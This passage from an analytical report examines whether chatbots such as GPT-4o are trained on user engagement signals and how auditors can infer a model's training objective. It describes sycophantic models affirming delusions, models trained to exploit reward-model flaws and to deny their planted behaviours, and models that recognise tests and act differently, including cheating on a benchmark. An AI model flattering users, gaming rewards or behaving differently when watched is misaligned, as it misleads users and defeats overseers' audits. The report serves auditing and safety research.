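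| Testers' worries | The model "felt" slightly off, but nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy | Staff set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy | Three unnamed employees |
| Version restored | More balanced | Also sycophantic | Altman's public post |

The disagreement over the testers matters most. If staff had identified the flattery before the launch, OpenAI released a model with a known fault because users liked it, but if they had only a vague unease about tone, OpenAI missed a fault it wasn't measuring. Both accounts could be literally true, since a conversation on Slack, the company's messaging system, may not count as a formal warning. Dated messages from the channel would settle what staff had identified before the launch.

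The claim about return visits is plausible, partly because OpenAI says its A/B tests record usage patterns. Four people giving the same account is also stronger evidence than one, though all four may have seen the same chart or heard about it from the same colleague. Nobody has published how large HH's lead was. Differences of 0.1% and 5% would both fit the description but would suggest very different rewards for flattery.

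Hill and Valentino-DeVries also found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died. HH was available for only a few days, so it can't explain crises that built up over weeks or months. GG might have contributed to some of the crises, but there was no comparison group, and some of these people might have become ill without a chatbot.

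### Training on users' choices

OpenAI's two public explanations leave it unclear how new the use of thumbs ratings was. In the first, OpenAI wrote that it teaches its models using signals "like thumbs-up / thumbs-down feedback", as if this were routine. In the second, published days later, it said the April update had added a reward based on these ratings.

*Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google* (Schechner, Jin and Hagey, 2025), a Wall Street Journal investigation, reports that ChatGPT sometimes shows a user two answers and asks which is better, and that it was doing so millions of times a day. People involved in training told the reporters that much of GPT-4o's popularity came from training on these choices, a method known internally as "local user preference optimization", or LUPO. Some staff warned that relying too heavily on such signals could make the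 model unsafe, but engineers kept using them in later updates because the model was so popular.

If this account is right, the thumbs reward was added to a model that user preferences had already shaped, so removing the reward would not have produced a version free of engagement objectives. This might also explain why GG was sycophantic, although no published experiment has tested the idea.

The reporters add that early versions of GPT-4o trained heavily on user signals barely improved on internal tests of science and reasoning. Users liked something about these versions that the tests didn't measure, which could have been clearer writing, a better sense of what people were asking for, or flattery. The test results don't show that the model became less accurate, since its scores didn't fall.

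The name LUPO would help an auditor with access to OpenAI's files, because a search for "engagement" might miss relevant data that engineers had filed under "preference".

### Usage goals after the rollback

OpenAI's next default model, GPT-5, released in August 2025, was less validating. Common Sense Media, a non-profit that rates technology for families, worked with Stanford psychiatrists to test it. They found it better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems, though it still missed harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation. Some users complained that it was colder and that they had lost a friend. By releasing it, OpenAI showed that it didn't always choose the model users were most attached to.

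Four employees with access to the company's Slack told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that in October Turley declared a "Code Orange", meaning an urgent competitive problem, and wrote that the safer chatbot wasn't connecting with users. He linked to a memo of goals, one of which was to increase daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

A company can pursue such a goal without an engagement objective in the sense used here. It could make the app faster, advertise it, or launch a cheaper subscription, none of which would change what the model writes. But the goal gives people choosing between two versions of a model a reason to prefer the one users return to. An auditor would want to know whether OpenAI counted daily use in a version's favor when it A/B tested its next models.

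OpenAI treats return visits as a sign that ChatGPT is useful, and calls its aim "healthy engagement". Its own tests of HH are a counterexample. According to employees, people returned more to that version, which the company soon judged a mistake. However, the test involved a small number of users, and some of them might have tired of the flattery after a few months. The people who complained in public also may not have been typical.

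Return visits also don't show whether a user is satisfied or dependent. After GPT-5's release, OpenAI analysed a sample of conversations and estimated that 0.15% of users showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. With 800 million weekly users, that would be 1.2 million people. OpenAI also estimated that 0.07% of users, which would be 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. Someone in either group who opens the app every day adds as much to the daily figure as someone who opens it every day to plan meals.

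In December 2025 Altman declared a "code red" in a memo to staff. According to Search Engine Land's *OpenAI hits pause on ChatGPT ads as CEO declares a ‘code red’*, he wanted urgent improvements in ChatGPT's personalisation, speed, reliability and range, as Google's Gemini was catching up. Schechner and colleagues report that he also wanted better use of user signals. Eight months earlier, OpenAI had admitted giving too much attention to short-term feedback. Better use might mean giving more weight to the same clicks, which would make another model like HH more likely. Or it might mean separating the clicks users give for useful answers from those they give for compliments, which would make such a model less likely.

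### What OpenAI changed

After the rollback, OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to explicitly approve each model's behaviour, considering testers' impressions as well as quantitative results. It also planned to let volunteers try some models before release, and to announce even subtle updates and their known limitations. Announcing updates would help outside auditors most, because they would know when to repeat a test. OpenAI had not announced the April update in advance, and it conceded that its release notes had given too little detail.

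OpenAI has also tried to recover some of GPT-4o's appeal. Fortune (2026) reports that in developing GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, the company took account of feedback from users who preferred the older model's warmth. Users can now choose a base style, such as "friendly", and adjust how warm and enthusiastic the chatbot is, which is different from making it warmer for everyone. Ibrahim and colleagues found that models trained to be warm made more mistakes, so an auditor should check the accuracy of each style separately. Testing only the default could miss errors that affect users who chose a warmer style.

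Other changes seem to discourage longer conversations. In March 2026 OpenAI reduced the teasers at the end of ChatGPT's replies. The default model it released in May, GPT-5.5 Instant, avoids unnecessary follow-up questions when people ask for casual advice, according to Axios' *OpenAI makes default ChatGPT more personal* (2026). OpenAI would have had little reason to do this if it only wanted as many messages as possible, but it might well have done it to get people to return the next day, because pointless questions are annoying.

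OpenAI reported that the same model made 52.5% fewer hallucinated claims than GPT-5.3 Instant on high-stakes questions in fields such as medicine and law, and 37.3% fewer inaccurate claims in difficult conversations that users had flagged for factual errors. The second figure reflects a sensible use of user feedback, to find mistakes to check rather than as a score to maximise. But it probably overstates the improvement in ordinary use. If the older model wrote the flagged answers, OpenAI tested the new model on conversations where the older one was known to have failed. A new model that was wrong just as often overall would still do better on those conversations, because many of its mistakes would occur in others. The test also leaves out errors that users never noticed.

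Advertising could strengthen the incentive to keep people talking. A flat subscription brings in the same amount whether a customer sends ten messages a month or a thousand, and each message costs money to answer. Adverts earn more when people see more of them. The Decoder reported that OpenAI was considering advertising to people who don't pay, and that an internal task force had asked staff whether the company was becoming "too much like Meta", from which it had hired many people. The code red briefly put the advertising plans on hold, but in January 2026 OpenAI announced a trial of adverts in ChatGPT in the United States and promised that they would not influence its answers. Even if OpenAI keeps that promise, it will earn more from adverts if people use ChatGPT for longer.

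### Live training at Chai and Meta

Some companies have published papers about training models in deployed products with rewards based on user behaviour. These papers are more precise than leaks or blog posts because they state the signal, the method and the result.

*Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine et al., 2023) describes an early example from Chai Research, whose app lets people chat with AI characters. A reward model predicted, from users' past behaviour, how engaging a reply would be. The chatbot drafted several replies and the app sent the one with the highest score, so Chai didn't need to retrain the chatbot. In tests on groups of 10,000 new users, conversations became up to 70% longer, and retention rose by more than 30% for a chatbot built on GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model. That chatbot was weak by current standards, so the method may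 have increased engagement more than it would with a stronger one.

Meta applied a similar idea to advertising. Facebook offers advertisers a tool that rewrites their text, and *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang et al., 2025) describes how the company trained a model for it. Meta based the reward on which past adverts had attracted more clicks. In a ten-week A/B test with nearly 35,000 advertisers, people clicked on adverts 6.7% more often when advertisers had the new model than when they had one trained to imitate good examples.

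| System | Behaviour rewarded | Use of the reward | Live result | Measure of accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chai's characters (2023) | Signs of an engaging reply | Choosing among drafts | Conversations up to 70% longer | None |
| Meta's chatbot (2025) | Predicted hearts | Reinforcement learning | Hearts up 9.7% or 28%, depending on the weight | Indirect, through a helpfulness score that fell 4% or 16% |
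| Meta's advert writer (2025) | Clicks on past adverts | Reinforcement learning | Click rate up 6.7% | None |

These cases leave little doubt that companies can train or steer a generative model to increase engagement, but they provide much less evidence about accuracy. The advert-writing model may have gained clicks by putting the price first or by overstating what the product does, and the click rate doesn't show which. El and Zou's sales experiment gives a reason to check for overstatement, although it used simulated customers. Meta could check by counting the claims that the model added to a sample of adverts.

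### The states' lawsuits

On 14 October 2026, the attorneys general of eight American states sued OpenAI in their own state courts. They allege that the company misled people about the safety of ChatGPT, which they say has encouraged delusions and given dangerous medical advice. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, write that the states cite sycophancy and the imitation of human emotion as evidence that OpenAI set out to manipulate users, increase engagement and create dependence. *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (People's Daily Online, 2026) summarises the theory similarly, saying that an agreeable, seemingly compassionate chatbot wins people's trust so that they spend more time with it.

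No court has ruled on these allegations. The states coordinated the eight suits, share the same lawyers and use long identical passages, so the suits don't amount to eight independent investigations. The main accusation is that OpenAI made false claims about safety, so a state might win without showing that engagement influenced training.

OpenAI replied that it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and pointed to parental controls and reminders to take breaks (*Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens*, 2026). It told the Associated Press that teenagers spend an average of under 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT and that nearly nine in ten teenage users use it for learning, information, skill-building or productivity (Levy, 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*). The average is relevant to whether ChatGPT is addictive in general,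 but it provides little information about the heaviest users. If 98 teenagers used ChatGPT for ten minutes a day and two used it for four hours, the average would still be under 15 minutes.

The complaints contain less inside information about training than the headlines might suggest. Florida sued first, in June 2026, alleging that OpenAI had designed ChatGPT to act as a "friend, ally, collaborator, or even romantic partner" to maximise engagement and subscription revenue, as Shanley reports in *Florida sues Open AI, Sam Altman*. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) quotes the 2017 private diary of OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, including the line "Making the money for us sounds great and all." Florida took the quotes from press coverage of a trial between Elon Musk and the company. They concern whether OpenAI should become a for-profit business, and Brockman wrote them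 five years before ChatGPT existed, so they can't show how OpenAI trained it.

Florida also alleges that ChatGPT's memory draws people "further and further into engagement" by reinforcing what they have told it. This is consistent with OpenAI's remark that memory can sometimes worsen sycophancy, but Florida makes a stronger claim about the feature's purpose and effect. In the complaint, the state claims personal knowledge only of the defendants' public statements. It alleges everything else "upon information and belief", the usual legal phrase for things a plaintiff believes but can't yet prove.

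Florida bases its claim of sycophancy partly on OpenAI's public admission in April 2025 that GPT-4o had become overly supportive, according to PPC Land. The state also cites a Washington Post analysis of 47,000 ChatGPT conversations, which found that the chatbot told users "yes" about ten times as often as "no". This ratio means little without a baseline, because people ask plenty of questions whose honest answer is yes, such as whether ChatGPT can shorten an email.

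The eight states use similar material. Iowa's petition cites lawsuits by bereaved families, according to *Kansas AG moves to sue OpenAI over safety of ChatGPT* (Opsahl, 2026). Bernard and Hendrix also mention whistleblowers and OpenAI's admissions about a security incident involving its agents. Such sources can support a claim that OpenAI knew of dangers, but a training record would be better evidence of what it rewarded in training. Texas has since filed its own suit, alleging that the chatbot is addictive to children, according to Law360's *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*.

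### Gaps in the record

The public knows about HH because it failed conspicuously. If a milder version had raised return visits by the same amount without drawing ridicule, OpenAI would have had no reason to publish an explanation, and journalists might never have asked about it. The known cases are therefore probably more extreme than typical ones, and they can't be used to estimate how often companies choose which model to release based on engagement.

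The evidence also comes from people with reasons to slant their accounts. OpenAI wanted to reassure its users, some of the employees who spoke to reporters had worried about safety for years, and the states want to win their cases. This is less of a problem when the accounts agree on something that reflects badly on the speaker, as when OpenAI admitted that it released the model because users liked it, despite its testers' doubts.

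Most of these records concern OpenAI. Google, Anthropic and xAI haven't published anything comparable about an update that went wrong, but that isn't evidence about whether they use such signals. OpenAI looks worse partly because it explained itself, so an auditor who ranked companies by their number of damaging public documents would penalise openness.

Even the account of HH lacks the numbers needed to connect engagement to accuracy. OpenAI hasn't disclosed the weight on the thumbs reward or the results of the A/B test. No one has published how often HH made factual errors compared with the candidates it beat, all of which had scored well on tests of intelligence. The episode is good evidence that user approval helped produce a flattering model, but nobody has shown that the model got more facts wrong. Some of the missing records may become public, since New York's attorney general subpoenaed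 OpenAI in June 2026 for documents on how it maintains engagement and on its models' sycophancy, according to Ynetnews' *IPO-bound OpenAI hit with new probe over ChatGPT safety practices*.

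## Working back from a model's answers to its training objective

Records like those on the GPT-4o update are rare, so an auditor usually has to infer a model's training objective from its answers. The answers alone can't identify the objective, because different rewards can produce identical behaviour. But she can rule out other explanations, and more of them as her access improves.

### Other causes of the same answers

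Suppose a chatbot keeps telling users that their business plans are brilliant. It may have learned this from users' thumbs-up ratings, from self-help forums in its pretraining text, or from paid annotators who liked upbeat answers. The company may have asked for enthusiasm in the system prompt or trained the chatbot to have a warm persona. The chatbot's memory may also contain a note that a particular user is easily discouraged.

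| Possible cause | Useful test | How the test can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining text | See how the base model continues similar conversations | A base model may not answer the question at all |
| Annotators' tastes | Test a version from before user signals entered training | The annotators' instructions may have changed since |
| System prompt | Ask the same questions without it | The API may not run the same model as the app |
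| Memory | Ask the same questions from a new account | The new account may be in a different A/B group |
| Warm persona | Switch to the plainest style on offer | The setting may change only the prompt and leave trained warmth in place |

A system prompt alone can produce several kinds of sycophancy, without additional training. *Gotta Catch them all* used system prompts to elicit five sycophantic personas, along with a control prompt that told the model to put accuracy ahead of pleasing people. Flattery in an app is therefore weak evidence that the model's training rewarded flattery.

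Stopping flattery with a better prompt also doesn't show that the original prompt caused it. In *Models Can Critique Delusions in Isolation but Revert to Affirming Them*, Luthra (2026) tested Claude Haiku 5.5, DeepSeek V4-Flash and a Qwen model with simulated users who made delusional claims. When the model was told at the fourth turn to be honest, it disagreed openly, but within a few turns it was affirming the claims again. An auditor who stopped after one honest reply would have thought the instruction had worked.

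The models rejected the same claims when shown them outside the conversation, so they had the knowledge to disagree. Luthra suspects that a model's own earlier replies keep it agreeing, but hasn't tested this and ran most of the interventions on only one model. An auditor could test it by replacing the model's earlier replies with neutral ones and generating the next reply. If the flattery disappears, the earlier replies were sustaining it, though something else must have caused the first flattering reply.

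### Comparing versions from outside

An auditor with no special access learns most when a company updates its model, if she tested the old version first. She also needs a control, ideally a version the company has frozen.

Suppose the share of replies that side with a mistaken user rises from 20% to 32% in the updated model and from 20% to 23% in the frozen one over the same period. The frozen model shouldn't have changed, so its 3-point rise probably reflects something else, such as a change in the AI that plays the user. Subtracting that rise gives an estimated effect of 12 − 3 = 9 points for the update. The subtraction makes the estimate less biased but noisier. With 500 independent replies for each of the four percentages, the true effect could be anywhere from about 2 to 16 points.

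Even a precise estimate wouldn't show which part of the update was responsible. OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o combined a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings with changes to memory and fresher data. If a company withdraws an update and the flattery fades, the auditor can be more confident that the update caused it, but she still can't separate the effects of the individual changes. She could make progress over many updates if the company announced which ones added or reweighted user signals.

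Improved answers don't show that a company has stopped rewarding engagement, either. Researchers at City University of New York and King's College London tested several chatbots by posing as a user with symptoms of psychosis. According to 404 Media's *Researchers Simulated a Delusional User to Test Chatbot Safety*, Grok and Gemini encouraged the delusions, while Claude and the newer ChatGPT model discouraged them. A newer model could do better because the company dropped an engagement reward, added safety training or changed the system prompt.

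Finding rare behaviour requires a more active search. *BLOOM-WILT* (Skapars and Manino, 2026) extends BLOOM, a tool in which one language model invents scenarios, plays the user and scores the conversations. BLOOM-WILT uses the scores to learn which approaches work. It also blends the target model's probabilities for each next word with those the same model would give if told to misbehave. This produces replies that the ordinary model could plausibly write but seldom does.

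The method beat BLOOM in 30 of 32 combinations of four small models and eight behaviours, including reinforcing delusions. In one Qwen model, the average severity score for encouraging self-harm rose from 51% to 100%. A judge rated conversations that were chosen for being bad, so these percentages don't estimate how often users would encounter the behaviour.

If such a search finds delusion-affirming replies in every model, finding them in one provides no evidence about how that model was trained. The number of attempts needed is more informative. If the search takes 400 attempts on the version before an update and 20 on the version after it, the update probably made the behaviour easier to reach. The auditor would need next-word probabilities for both versions, which consumer apps don't show.

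### Training reference models

A more direct test is to train one copy of the starting model on user signals and another on annotators' ratings, keep everything else the same, and check which copy the released model more closely resembles. The company can run this test, as can an auditor with access to the starting model. Han and colleagues' versions with different weights on predicted hearts could serve as the comparison copies for Meta's chatbot.

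Suppose the copy trained on annotators' ratings agrees with mistaken users on 20% of prompts and the copy trained on engagement does so on 35%. The released model agrees on 33 of 100. The engagement copy makes this result more likely by a factor of:

(0.35/0.20)³³ × (0.65/0.80)⁶⁷ ≈ 95

The calculation compares only two candidates, so its result isn't decisive. It leaves out, for example, a model trained on annotators' ratings and then given a warm system prompt, which might also agree 33% of the time. The auditor should therefore include a reference model for each serious rival, and several trained copies of each, because two training runs with the same reward can differ by chance.

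Odd side effects are better evidence of a model's training objective than general traits such as warmth, which have many possible causes. For example, few rewards other than the predicted hearts used by Han and colleagues would teach a model to say "bye" to people who aren't leaving. An auditor who knows how a product collects feedback can predict such side effects before she looks for them, which keeps her from treating any strange habit as a clue.

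Outsiders usually have to train their reference models from an open model. The comparison then mixes the effect of the reward with every other difference between the open model and the company's, so a resemblance on one trait is weak evidence that the two were trained on similar rewards. The evidence is stronger if the open model develops the same unusual cluster of habits when trained for engagement but not when trained on any other reward.

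### Testing the reward and the launch decisions

An auditor with access to the company's reward model can test directly which features raise its scores. She can give it pairs of answers that differ in one respect, such as a compliment, and compare the scores. The answers should be of equal length, or she may mistake the effect of length for the effect of praise.

The combined reward matters more than any single score. Suppose the company's main reward model gives a plain answer 1.2 and a flattering one 1.0, while the model that predicts thumbs-ups gives them 0.3 and 0.8. With a weight of w on thumbs-ups, the totals are:

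plain: 1.2 + 0.3w

flattering: 1.0 + 0.8w

The two answers' totals are equal when w, the weight on user signals, is 0.4. The plain answer wins by 0.1 when w is 0.2, and the flattering answer wins by the same margin when w is 0.6. If the company used 0.6, its user signals reversed the ranking for this pair. An auditor could repeat the comparison on thousands of prompts and report how often removing the user signals changes the winner.

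A reversed ranking is evidence about the reward, but the trained model's answers may not closely reflect that reward. The strongest check is to retrain the model with w set to zero, which may take a lot of compute for a large model. An approximation that takes less compute is to generate, say, 64 answers to each prompt from the starting model, pick the highest-scoring answer under each set of reward weights, and compare the picks. This shows how the reward would shift the model's answers, but it misses anything that the starting model almost never writes.

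User behaviour can also influence which version of a model the company releases, so the auditor needs the launch criteria that the company wrote before each A/B test. If the criteria rank users' daily return first and treat accuracy only as a minimum standard, she knows that daily return decided between the versions that met the standard. Criteria written after the test are less reliable, because people can present the winner's strengths as the reasons for choosing it.

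The losing candidates are also useful to an auditor. Suppose a company has run 12 tests with two versions in each, and the more flattering version won 10 times. If flattery had nothing to do with the choice, the more flattering version would win 10 or more times in only about 2% of such sets of tests. This would be evidence of selection for flattery, or for something that accompanies it, even if no document mentions it. However, the auditor must be able to run the losing versions to compare them, and companies have little reason to keep them.

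### Looking inside the model

With access to a model's weights, researchers can look for internal features that represent user approval. One way is to give the model pairs of conversations that differ mainly in whether the user seems pleased, then compute the difference between its activations. Researchers can then add that difference to the activations while the model writes, a technique called steering, to test whether the feature affects the answer. They can also use a sparse autoencoder to break the activations into many separate features that people can try to label.

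Comparing how strongly a feature for approval affects answers in different versions of a model is more useful than finding the feature in one version. Any model that understands conversations has to represent whether people are pleased, so the feature's presence doesn't show that anyone trained the model to seek approval. If the feature barely affected answers before the company added user signals to training and strongly affected them afterwards, engagement training becomes a better explanation. The auditor would still have to check that training on annotators' ratings doesn't produce the same change.

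Sycophancy may also arise from what a model assumes about the user. *Verbalizing LLMs' assumptions to explain and control sycophancy* (2026) found that, in transcripts of delusional conversations, three large models strongly assumed that users wanted emotional support, belonging or companionship. These assumptions grew stronger over the course of the conversations in GPT-4o and Gemini but weakened in a Llama model. A model could therefore be validating people because it wrongly assumes that is what they want, and training on user ratings is only one way it might have learned to assume this.

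Researchers can sometimes find the parts of a network involved in a behaviour without knowing how they arose. *A Few Bad Neurons* (2026) describes an attempt to isolate and correct neurons linked to sycophancy. Its tests covered how far the model mirrored the user's position, whether it favoured the user's idea over someone else's, and whether it accepted delusional statements. Such a correction could be useful even if nobody learned which reward shaped those neurons.

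### How well auditors find what researchers planted

Nobody knows the true objective of most commercial chatbots in enough detail to check an auditor's conclusions against it. Researchers have therefore planted objectives or behaviours in models and asked auditors to find them.

In Anthropic's 2025 study of hidden objectives, four teams investigated a model that researchers had trained to exploit supposed flaws in reward models, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate. The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data found the objective, while the fourth, which lacked that access, did not. The objective resembled engagement in that the model pursued a high score at the expense of what users wanted, but the scores came from imaginary reward models rather than real users' behaviour.

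*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) replaced the human teams with an AI investigator to repeat the exercise thousands of times. The researchers planted one of 14 behaviours in each copy of Llama 3.3 70B, using either example conversations or 40,000 fictional documents describing the behaviour. They then trained each copy not to confess, using either a milder or a stronger method, which gave 56 models in all.

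The investigator could always chat with the model and set its system prompt. In most trials, the investigator had one extra tool. After each investigation, it made ten guesses about the planted behaviour and succeeded if any were correct.

| Investigator's tools | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Chat, plus a helper that has the model continue many pieces of raw text | 58.0% |
| Chat, plus a helper that has the model write users' messages | 53.2% |
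| Chat, plus a helper that supplies the opening words of many answers | 51.6% |
| Chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus transcripts from Petri, an automated auditing tool | 30.9% |
| Chat, plus steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three techniques improved the investigator's results only when it had the helper. Without the helper, it did no better than with chat alone, partly because it rarely used the techniques well. Honesty steering hurt the investigation because the steered models produced confessions to faults they didn't have, which the investigator then pursued.

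Access to the model's internals did not always help. On models trained on documents, with the milder training against confession, the five internal tools raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9%. After the stronger training, they lowered it by three or four points. Investigators can also fail to use accurate internal evidence. In one case, a sparse autoencoder pointed to a directly relevant feature, the format of programming tests, but the investigator kept asking general questions about coding.

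Success depended heavily on how the models were trained. Averaged across tools, the success rate was 51.3% on the easiest group, which was trained on documents, and 22.2% on the hardest, which was trained on conversations and then given the stronger training against confession. Engagement training acts on a model's replies, so the results for models trained on conversations are probably the better guide, although a company has no obvious reason to train a flattering chatbot to deny that it flatters.

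Several planted behaviours resembled the results of engagement training. One group of models flattered users, and another steered conversations towards emotional attachment. The investigator found both reliably just by chatting, because they appeared in ordinary replies. Models that deferred to mistaken users were harder to identify. The investigator succeeded in 17 of 64 runs using chat alone and in 41 using Petri's transcripts, perhaps because the deference often emerged only over several turns. The investigator also tended to mistake steadily growing excitement for sycophancy.

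The most relevant example of selective harm was a model that gave only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers and behaved normally with everyone else. Chatting with the model was rarely enough to reveal this. When the helper had the model write users' messages, the model invented users who said they worked at Anthropic, which led the investigator to the right question in 14 or 15 of 16 runs. The same technique might expose a chatbot that flatters only lonely people, if its training left a similar trace.

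But Sheshadri and colleagues didn't train any of these models on user behaviour. An investigator that correctly reports "this model seeks attachment" has found a behaviour but not what caused it. Allowing ten guesses is also generous. Every model had a planted behaviour, so the success rates don't show how often an investigator would report one in a model that had none.

Real engagement training may also be harder to detect. Sheshadri and colleagues note that narrow fine-tuning changes a small, readable part of a model's internals, and that behaviour that emerges more diffusely may leave fewer clues. However, their investigator ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, and a stronger model might do better.

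### Combining the evidence

Most of this evidence shifts the odds without settling the question, and Bayes' rule gives the size of the shift:

odds after = odds before × (chance of the evidence if engagement-trained / chance of it otherwise)

Suppose an auditor starts with a 30% probability that a company trained its model on user behaviour, or odds of 3 to 7. Her output test flags 80% of models trained that way and 30% of other models. If it flags this one, the odds rise by a factor of 80/30, to 8 to 7, or a probability of 53%. Although the test catches most models trained on user behaviour, the probability is only slightly above half because the test also flags many other models, and those are more common.

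She then obtains a launch memo in which daily return is the deciding measure. If 70% of companies that train on engagement would have such a memo and 10% of other companies would, the memo is seven times more likely under engagement training. The odds that the company trained on engagement become 8 to 1, a probability of about 89%.

This multiplication assumes that the memo adds independent information. An internal complaint about flattery wouldn't add much, since staff would complain about a flattering model whatever caused the flattery. If the complaint were only 1.5 times as likely under engagement training as without it, the probability would rise from 53% to 63%. A second flattery test on similar prompts has the same weakness, because the annotators or system prompt that caused a false alarm on the first test would probably cause one on the second.

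The result also depends on the starting probability. An auditor who began at 10% would reach 23% after the output test and 67% after the memo. Two people can therefore interpret the same evidence correctly and still disagree, so an audit should publish its starting assumptions as well as its final figure.

The auditor has to estimate the test's error rates from models whose training she already knows, and there may be few of them. Suppose she tried it on ten models trained for engagement and ten that weren't, and it flagged eight of the first group and three of the second. The 95% confidence intervals for the true flag rates would be 44% to 97% and 7% to 65%. If the true rates were 44% for engagement-trained models and 65% for the others, a flag would be evidence against engagement training.

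A high probability that a company used an engagement objective also doesn't show that the objective produced a particular answer. In the earlier two-answer example, an engagement weight of 1 raised the share of stirring answers from 16% to 34%. Without it, about 18 of every 34 stirring answers, or just over half, would have been calm. If the auditor is 89% sure that the model was trained this way, there is about a 47% chance that engagement accounts for any one stirring answer. She could still say with some confidence that the objective made stirring answers more common.

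### When a model treats the audit as a test

All these output tests rely on a model behaving the same way for an auditor as for an ordinary user. Newer models often recognise when they are being tested, and some then answer differently.

The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, tests models before release. In May 2026 it published a report on how oversight might weaken, for which it interviewed 25 experts (AISI, *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*). By December it had evidence from Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), who found in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make it possible to oversee AI systems were weakening, some faster than they had expected.

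A model can recognise a test without changing what it does, so Anthropic looked for internal signs that awareness of a test had shaped a substantive choice. It found them in 43% of its audit transcripts for its recent model Claude Mythos 5.2 and 36% for Opus 5.5. But *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) points out that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how much behaviour changed or in which direction.

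Reading what a model writes isn't a reliable way to tell whether it has recognized that it is being tested. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the think tank IAPS, cites AISI tests in which the older Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed its awareness in only 2.3% of interactions. Apollo Research (2026), which tests models for deception, warns that evaluation awareness "undermines the evidentiary basis for evaluations" and gets harder to detect as models improve.

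Two experiments from November 2026 suggest that a model's behavior depends more on what it thinks a test measures than on whether it suspects a test. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how six models handled warnings and restrictions during long tasks. All six did worse in evaluations than in comparable real use, the opposite of what one would expect if they were behaving better to look good in tests. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it the evaluation's correct objective shifted its success rate substantially, and telling it a wrong objective shifted the rate in the opposite direction.

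peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, seems at first to contradict this. In a task designed to tempt models into cheating, a single added line cut Claude Fable 5.2's cheating from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's barely moved. But the line said that the benchmark "measures agent behaviour", which hints at the objective, so the results may be compatible. The author calls the work very tentative, and it used only one environment for this comparison.

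Neither experiment measured flattery, but an auditor should still avoid prompts that reveal what she is looking for. A question in which the user is obviously wrong and begs for approval may look like a test and produce an unusually honest answer. The auditor is less likely to have this problem if she buries a similar mistake in a long request for help with a spreadsheet.

Suppose test awareness means that the output test flags only 45% of engagement-trained models instead of 80%, and still flags 30% of others. If the initial probability that a model was engagement-trained is 30%, a flag now raises it to 39% instead of 53%. A clean result loses even more of its value as evidence, because it now lowers the probability only to 25% instead of 11%. Passing the test is therefore very little evidence that a company didn't train its model for engagement. If the auditor measured the 80% rate on older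 reference models that rarely recognised tests, she wouldn't know that the rate had fallen.

Companies can check for the problem by scoring real conversations the same way, with users' details removed, and comparing the results with those from the test. Hsu and Arnesen report that OpenAI has begun to track this gap for agent safety. An outside auditor can ask users to donate their chats, though volunteers may not be typical users.

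### Who can compel access

Most of the stronger tests need material that companies don't publish. Several laws can force disclosure, but few were written to reveal what a model was rewarded for.

| Route | Who can use it | What it can reach | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Digital Services Act | The European Commission and approved researchers | Data, algorithms and explanations of how they work | The company can object on grounds of security or trade secrets |
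| US Federal Trade Commission orders | The commission | Written answers and internal documents | The public may see only general findings |
| State companion-chatbot laws | State officials and, in California, injured users | Mainly safety procedures | No general duty to disclose training rewards |
| Court discovery | The parties to a lawsuit | Emails, test results, training records and testimony | Judges often keep the material confidential |

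On paper, the European Commission has the broadest power. Under the Digital Services Act, it can order a designated company to provide access to its databases and algorithms and to explain them. Researchers must apply for data through a national regulator, show that they are independent of commercial interests, and tie the request to a systemic risk in the EU. Serious harm to mental well-being counts as such a risk, so researchers can argue for access to A/B results on sycophancy. ChatGPT's designation is so recent that nobody yet knows whether that argument will succeed.

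In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta, Character Technologies and xAI, to answer questions about companion chatbots. It asked how they make money from user engagement and how they test for harm. The commission used its power to study an industry without accusing anyone of breaking the law. Such studies can take years; it sent similar orders to social media and video companies in December 2020 and published its report in September 2024.

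State laws on companion chatbots are narrower. California's, passed in 2025, requires operators to have procedures for users who express suicidal thoughts and, from July 2027, to report each year on how often they referred users to crisis services. New York's requires similar procedures and regular reminders that the user is talking to a machine. An auditor can use California's reports to check whether safeguards exist, but the reports needn't mention thumbs-ups or return visits. California's law also lets injured users sue, which may matter more because discovery can force an operator to hand over internal records.

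Discovery can produce the most specific evidence, because lawyers can request named documents and question the people who wrote them. The states suing OpenAI could ask for the weight given to the reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the launch criteria for each version of GPT-4o, and the Slack messages about sycophancy. OpenAI can object that a request is irrelevant or too broad, and a settlement may end the case before the evidence becomes public. State attorneys general can also issue subpoenas before they sue, as New York's did in June 2026.

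A request for evidence should cover the models as well as the documents about them. American courts expect companies to preserve relevant evidence once they can foresee a lawsuit, but a company may not realise that a model rejected after an old A/B test is evidence. If the company has deleted that model, an auditor can still read why the other one was chosen, but she can no longer test how the rejected model would have answered.
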